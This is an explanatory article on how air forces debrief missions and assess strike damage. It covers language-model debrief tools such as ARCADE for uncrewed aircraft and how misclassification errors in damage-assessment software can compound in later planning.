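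A central question in the Minab case is what staff believed the software was doing for them. Logs cannot record this, so investigators can learn it only by asking the staff, preferably before they have read each other's accounts in the press. According to The Jerusalem Post, the formal investigation interviewed service members involved in the strike. Their answers may explain why some of them expected Maven to catch an outdated entry, but the Pentagon had not published those answers by late September.

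## Debriefing missions and assessing damage

Armed forces open formal investigations only after serious mistakes. After ordinary missions, aircrews hold a debrief, a structured review of what happened, why, and what should change. Intelligence staff separately estimate the physical and functional damage from each attack, which is called battle damage assessment. Planners rely on both sets of records, so a mistake in either can affect later missions.

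### From recordings to a lesson

Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot, describes the usual debrief in the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast discussion among former aircrew. The crew first works out what happened, then compares it with what they meant to do and asks why the two differed. A difference isn't always a mistake, because the crew may have adapted sensibly to something unexpected. A crew can also fly exactly as planned and fail because the plan was bad.

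Suppose a reconnaissance flight is due to photograph a bridge at 10:20 but arrives at 10:26, after cloud has covered it. The recordings show that the flight left its tanker six minutes late because the tanker had moved and the pilot went to the old position. The tanker crew had announced the move by radio.

Mike Benitez, a former F-15E weapon systems officer who now works for the drone software company Shield AI, sorts errors into perception, decision and action. If the pilot never heard the call, the error was one of perception, and crews might agree to repeat such calls back. If the pilot heard it but expected the tanker to return, the error was in the decision. If the pilot meant to follow the tanker but typed in the wrong position, the error was in the action, and a lesson about radio calls would not help.

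The cause of a failure can occur well before the failure is visible. Benitez gives the example of a loss whose cause came five and a half minutes earlier, with four other conditions contributing. Tracing these causes takes experience, and crews often do it when they are tired. O'Mara said that a practice fight between four aircraft and four or eight opponents can mean a day of more than 12 hours, with the most important part of the debrief at the end.

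### What software can do at each step

The first job is to align the recordings in time. In the bridge example, the tanker's recording puts the radio call at 10:02:10, and the pilot's recording shows a change of radio frequency at 10:02:00. These times suggest that the pilot had already left the frequency and couldn't have heard the call. But if the tanker's clock was 15 seconds fast, the call came at 10:01:55, before the change, and the crew would have to look for a different cause.

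Good alignment also saves time. Benitez recalled that digital recorders captured eight cockpit screens in each F-15E, or 32 for a flight of four. Crews expected longer debriefs, but they became more efficient because an instructor could go straight to the right screen at the right moment.

Software can then label events such as take-off, contact with the tanker and the pass over the target. These labels make a long recording easier to search, but they also influence which parts the crew reviews. If the software marks a late arrival but misses an important radio call, a hurried crew may never replay the call.

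To compare the flight with the plan, software needs the plan in a form it can read, with times, positions and permitted margins. It can then flag the late departure from the tanker, but the delay alone doesn't show whether the pilot made a mistake or had a good reason to wait. O'Mara expected software to help mainly with reconstruction and did not expect it to identify root causes, at least for now.

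Heather Penney, the podcast's host, worried that pilots who receive a finished reconstruction might not learn to analyze events themselves, a skill they also need in flight. O'Mara replied that evidence should settle the question. A squadron could test this by having some trainees reconstruct flights by hand and others use the software, then comparing how well each group spots a developing error on later flights.

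### From SMMAAL to ARCADE

Debriefing is harder when an aircraft has no pilot to question. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly alongside crewed fighters. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it had not fielded any operationally by December 2026. In the same article, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, warned that data was already overwhelming operators in real time. Pilots may therefore have to wait until they land to learn why an uncrewed aircraft behaved as it did.

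In early demonstrations, software engineers searched through code and results to find out what an aircraft's software had done and why. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit for these aircraft, told a conference in 2026 that this would not work in a pilots' debrief. He wanted a language model that could explain what the software did at a given time and place, and why, Pflughoeft reported in Aerospace America.

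In early July 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory delivered a prototype of such a tool, the Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine (ARCADE), to Jensen's unit. ARCADE takes in pre-mission information and flight data, and pilots question it as if it were the uncrewed aircraft's pilot. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, said pilots could find the same answers in the raw data themselves. ARCADE is faster, which matters because a debrief may raise dozens of questions.

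ARCADE grew out of a research program called SMMAAL (Shared Mental Model Alignment via After-Action Explanations). Its researchers had learned from a Reaper drone unit how much crews rely on debriefs to improve their teamwork. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the tool, built for the computer game Minecraft. A person and a software agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards, the person can replay both points of view side by side, with markers where the agent made a decision, and ask the language model GPT-4 questions.

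With each question, GPT-4 receives the time when the person paused the replay, a file describing the mission and the agents' abilities, and a timeline of events, but not the video. The timeline lists each change in position, inventory or action. For one kind of agent, which follows a fixed decision tree, it also records which branch was active. If such an agent keeps chopping wood after its partner has enough, the person can ask which phase of the tree it was in and learn how to work with it better next time. But if the timeline leaves out the fact that caused the behaviour, GPT-4 has no basis for identifying the cause and may still produce a fluent answer.

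Gu and colleagues proposed a user study but reported no results from it. Participants would build three houses, some with the tool and some without it, while the researchers introduced random faults into the agent's perception, decisions or actions. The researchers would test whether participants could work out why the agent had behaved oddly. This would also be a good test for ARCADE, because the testers would know the true cause of each fault.

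Related research suggests that a structured review can help people find an AI's faults, but that a wrong explanation could still lead them to the wrong fault. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a structured after-action review for AI. People who used it found more of an AI's reasoning flaws than people who did not, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. In an earlier study cited by Gu and colleagues, a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour, based on the robot's logs, were clear but not consistently accurate.

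ARCADE's developers share some of these concerns. Andrew Heier, who leads the program, said invented answers and bias were obstacles to pilots' trust, and were especially hard to deal with because the language of commercial models differs from that of Air Force pilots. On the radio, for example, pilots say "tumbleweed" when they have lost track of what is happening, and a model that interpreted the word literally could misread the whole exchange. Heier said the team had made "novel AI advances" against these problems but did not describe them, and no accuracy figures appear to be public.

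The prototype arrived at a busy time for the unit. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the unit flew several missions from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, outside the usual test environment, with the Air Force's operational testers observing. Exercises like this could supply realistic questions for judging ARCADE's answers.

### Why did it turn?

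Suppose an uncrewed aircraft turns left at 10:14:32, and a pilot asks a language model why. The log contains a radar warning and a low fuel reading, and the model's output is that the aircraft turned to avoid the radar. That explanation is plausible, but a different program made the turn, and the language model only inferred the reason from the log. A pilot explaining their own turn can also misremember it, but they at least took part in the decision.

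The quickest check is to look at the order of events. If the warning reached the aircraft at 10:14:35, it can't have caused a turn three seconds earlier. The time of reception matters because another aircraft may have detected the radar much sooner. Benitez described a Shield AI tool, still experimental when he spoke, that examines the messages between uncrewed aircraft to work out what information each one had and when.

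The same tool displays the behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that leads from conditions to actions. If the active branch at 10:14:32 was "return for fuel", the explanation about the radar is wrong. A neural network that steers the aircraft directly has no readable branches, so its logs record its inputs and outputs but not the reason for its actions.

Engineers can also test whether the radar warning caused the turn by rerunning the same version of the flight software without it. If the aircraft still turns, the warning may still have mattered, because it and the low fuel might each have been enough alone. The engineers should therefore also rerun the software without the fuel reading alone, and then without either input. If the software makes some choices at random, they need to repeat each run many times.

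This takes longer than a debrief allows, so crews would probably save it for cases that could change tactics or software. For everyday questions, a tool could show the log entries behind each answer and reply "not recorded" when there are none.

Even after a fault is correctly diagnosed, the aircraft will make the same mistake the next day. Benitez said updates might come every three or six weeks, and planners have to work around the fault in the meantime. An update corrects every aircraft at once, which isn't possible when teaching human pilots. But the pilots then have to learn how the aircraft's behaviour has changed, and O'Mara warned that frequent updates could make the whole team perform worse if people can't keep up.

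### Automatic feedback on refuelling

Software can grade a routine manoeuvre more easily than it can explain a decision. In 2022, Popular Science's *How AI could help new Air Force pilots avoid costly mistakes* described a prototype for an F-15E training squadron. The squadron had been erasing its flight data after each debrief. The software calculated the correct approach speed from the aircraft's fuel weight and graded the landing against it.

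The Air Force now wants something similar for aerial refuelling. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*, reports on a request to small companies, with applications due by 25 November. Cameras on the KC-46 tanker already let an operator steer the refuelling boom from a screen. The new software would use video to track the tanker, the boom and the receiving aircraft. It would measure their positions, alignment and closing speed, compare these with the desired values, and give the crew quick feedback after landing. Crews currently rely on their own impressions, instructors' observations and manual review of video.

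The Vanguard USA's *Air Force seeks AI for KC-46 refueling debriefs*, citing a consulting firm's summary, says the software should produce a debrief within 15 minutes of receiving the video and agree with experienced instructors at least 95 percent of the time. However, if instructors rate 95 of every 100 refuellings as satisfactory, a program that rates all of them satisfactory will meet the agreement target without finding any of the poor ones. The target also measures the software against the subjective judgments that the Air Force wants to improve on. Testers could instead check the software's measurements of distance and speed against instruments, and report separately how many poor refuellings it catches.

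The request concerns training, but the recordings could also correct a planning assumption. If a schedule allows five minutes per aircraft and the videos show that seven is typical, a tanker serving eight aircraft in turn will finish 16 minutes late.

### What an attack achieved

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019, revised 2021) names three assessments that may lead to a recommendation to attack again: battle damage assessment, an assessment of unintended damage, and an assessment of how well the munitions worked. The Joint Targeting School still teaches the method in its five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026).

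After aircraft attack a radar station, a photograph may show physical damage, such as a hole in the roof, without showing whether the radar still functions. Even if the radar has stopped working, neighbouring radars may cover the same area, so the air defence network as a whole may have lost very little.

Physical damage is usually the quickest to judge, although smoke, cloud or the wait for the next satellite can delay the images. Judging whether the target still works can take days. Suppose staff think the radar is equally likely to be dead or working, and a working radar transmits on half of all days, at random. The chance that it is dead rises to 67 percent after one silent day and 89 percent after three. If the crew has deliberately switched the radar off, however, its silence is not evidence of damage.

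Opponents have good reason to mislead the people assessing damage. According to *Battle damage assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Britain did this after an air attack at Bluff Cove in the Falklands War. Fewer than 50 people had died, but the British military misled the media into reporting 400 to 900 killed and wounded. The exaggeration may have contributed to the weak resistance British troops met in their next assault.

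The 2026 campaign against Iran shows how far claims of destruction can exceed the evidence. American leaders said it had largely "obliterated" Iran's military infrastructure. By May, some classified US assessments estimated that about 70 percent of Iran's missile stockpile had survived, according to press reports summarised in Safehouse Briefing's *Signals to Watch* (2026). Safehouse Briefing argues that definitive damage assessments have never been available in real time, and that analysts can't tell from a collapsed tunnel entrance whether the weapons inside survived or how soon the enemy can use them again.

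Counting strikes is no substitute for assessing their effects. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck 13,000 targets in its first month, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

Faster planning can also increase the number of attacks whose results are not yet known. At 13,000 targets a month, a staff strikes about 430 a day. If each assessment takes three days, about 1,300 results are missing whenever the staff writes a new plan, and planning software can only make assumptions about them.

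### A total that is almost right

Software that assesses results from images could shorten the wait. Suppose 100 missions each try to disable one radar, and 70 succeed. Suppose also that the software correctly classifies 90 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures.

| | Recorded as success | Recorded as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually succeeded | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Actually failed | 6 | 24 | 30 |
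| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The software reports 69 successes, one short of the true number, but 13 of the 100 records are wrong. The total is close because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

The two kinds of error don't cancel out in the next plan. The staff sends aircraft back to the 31 radars recorded as failures, and seven of those flights are unnecessary. It also removes 69 radars from the map, six of which still work. If the next day's route passes ten of the 69 sites, chosen without regard to the errors, a planning tool would treat the route as clear, but there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of the ten radars is working.

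The nearly correct total is also a coincidence. If *S* of the 100 missions succeed, the software reports 0.9*S* + 0.2(100 − *S*) successes on average, or 20 + 0.7*S*. It reports 48 if only 40 succeed and 83 if 90 succeed, so it overstates the success of a bad campaign and understates that of a good one. A staff that knows the error rates can correct the total, since (69 − 20) ÷ 0.7 is 70, but this doesn't show which records are wrong.

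### Learning from its own mistakes

Errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose the staff used method A for 50 of the missions and method B for the other 50, and each succeeded 35 times. Method A produces a lot of visible damage even when the radar survives, so all six false successes come from it. Method B leaves little visible damage even when it works, so all seven false failures come from it. The records then show 41 successes for A and 28 for B, or 82 and 56 percent, even though the two methods worked equally well.

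A planning tool that learns from these records will choose method A. If the staff flies the next 100 missions with A, about 70 will succeed, but the software will again mistake two in five failures for successes and report about 82. The new result will seem to confirm the old one. With 150 missions on record instead of 50, the tool's statistical margin of error will shrink, but its estimate will still be 12 percentage points too high. Because the staff no longer flies method B, no new evidence can raise B's rating.

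The image software can keep repeating its errors in a similar way if engineers retrain it on its own past judgments. The training examples then include six working radars labelled as destroyed, so the software learns again that visible damage means success. Suppose the engineers then test two new versions against the 100 old records. A version that repeats every mistake scores 100 percent, while one that judges all 100 missions correctly scores 87 percent, so the engineers may discard the correct version.

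Debriefing tools could create the same loop. Gu and colleagues suggest using debrief transcripts to update the agent's behaviour. If the language model's explanation for a turn is fabricated and the pilot accepts it, the update would correct a fault that didn't exist and leave the real one in place.

### Keeping the errors out of the next plan

Damage assessment needs independent evidence as much as target validation does. If a photograph of a damaged roof wrongly suggests that the radar inside no longer works, a second photograph will probably mislead the analyst too, but a receiver that detects the radar's signals could show that the radar still works. Similarly, a ground radar's record of an uncrewed aircraft's path can reveal a fault in the aircraft's own position data.

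Staff can also check a random sample of the software's judgments by hand. They have a reason to re-examine recorded failures, because a second attack is costly, but few people re-examine recorded successes. If they check 20 of the 69 recorded successes against reliable evidence, they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the six errors. Sampling each method separately would help more. Of the 22 failures recorded for method B, seven were really successes, so a sample of ten would contain about three errors and suggest that B is better than its record. Engineers should train and test new versions on these checked cases and keep the software's unchecked labels separate.

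Allowing the software to answer "unknown" keeps some errors out of the records. Suppose it sets aside the 20 least clear missions, half of which succeeded. It then records 60 successes and 20 failures, with two errors in each group. The map now omits two working radars instead of six. The staff reports 60 recorded successes, 20 recorded failures and 20 unknowns instead of the single figure of 69.

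How to treat an unknown depends on the decision. A route planner should assume the radar still works, while an intelligence officer should put it near the top of the list for another look. Someone comparing methods A and B shouldn't simply drop the unknowns, because most of them may come from the method that leaves little visible damage.

The label also has to stay with the record as it passes from one office to the next. Safehouse Briefing notes that political leaders often want immediate proof of success, while intelligence assessments arrive slowly and with caveats. If a summary allows only "destroyed" or "not destroyed", staff will feel pressure to guess.
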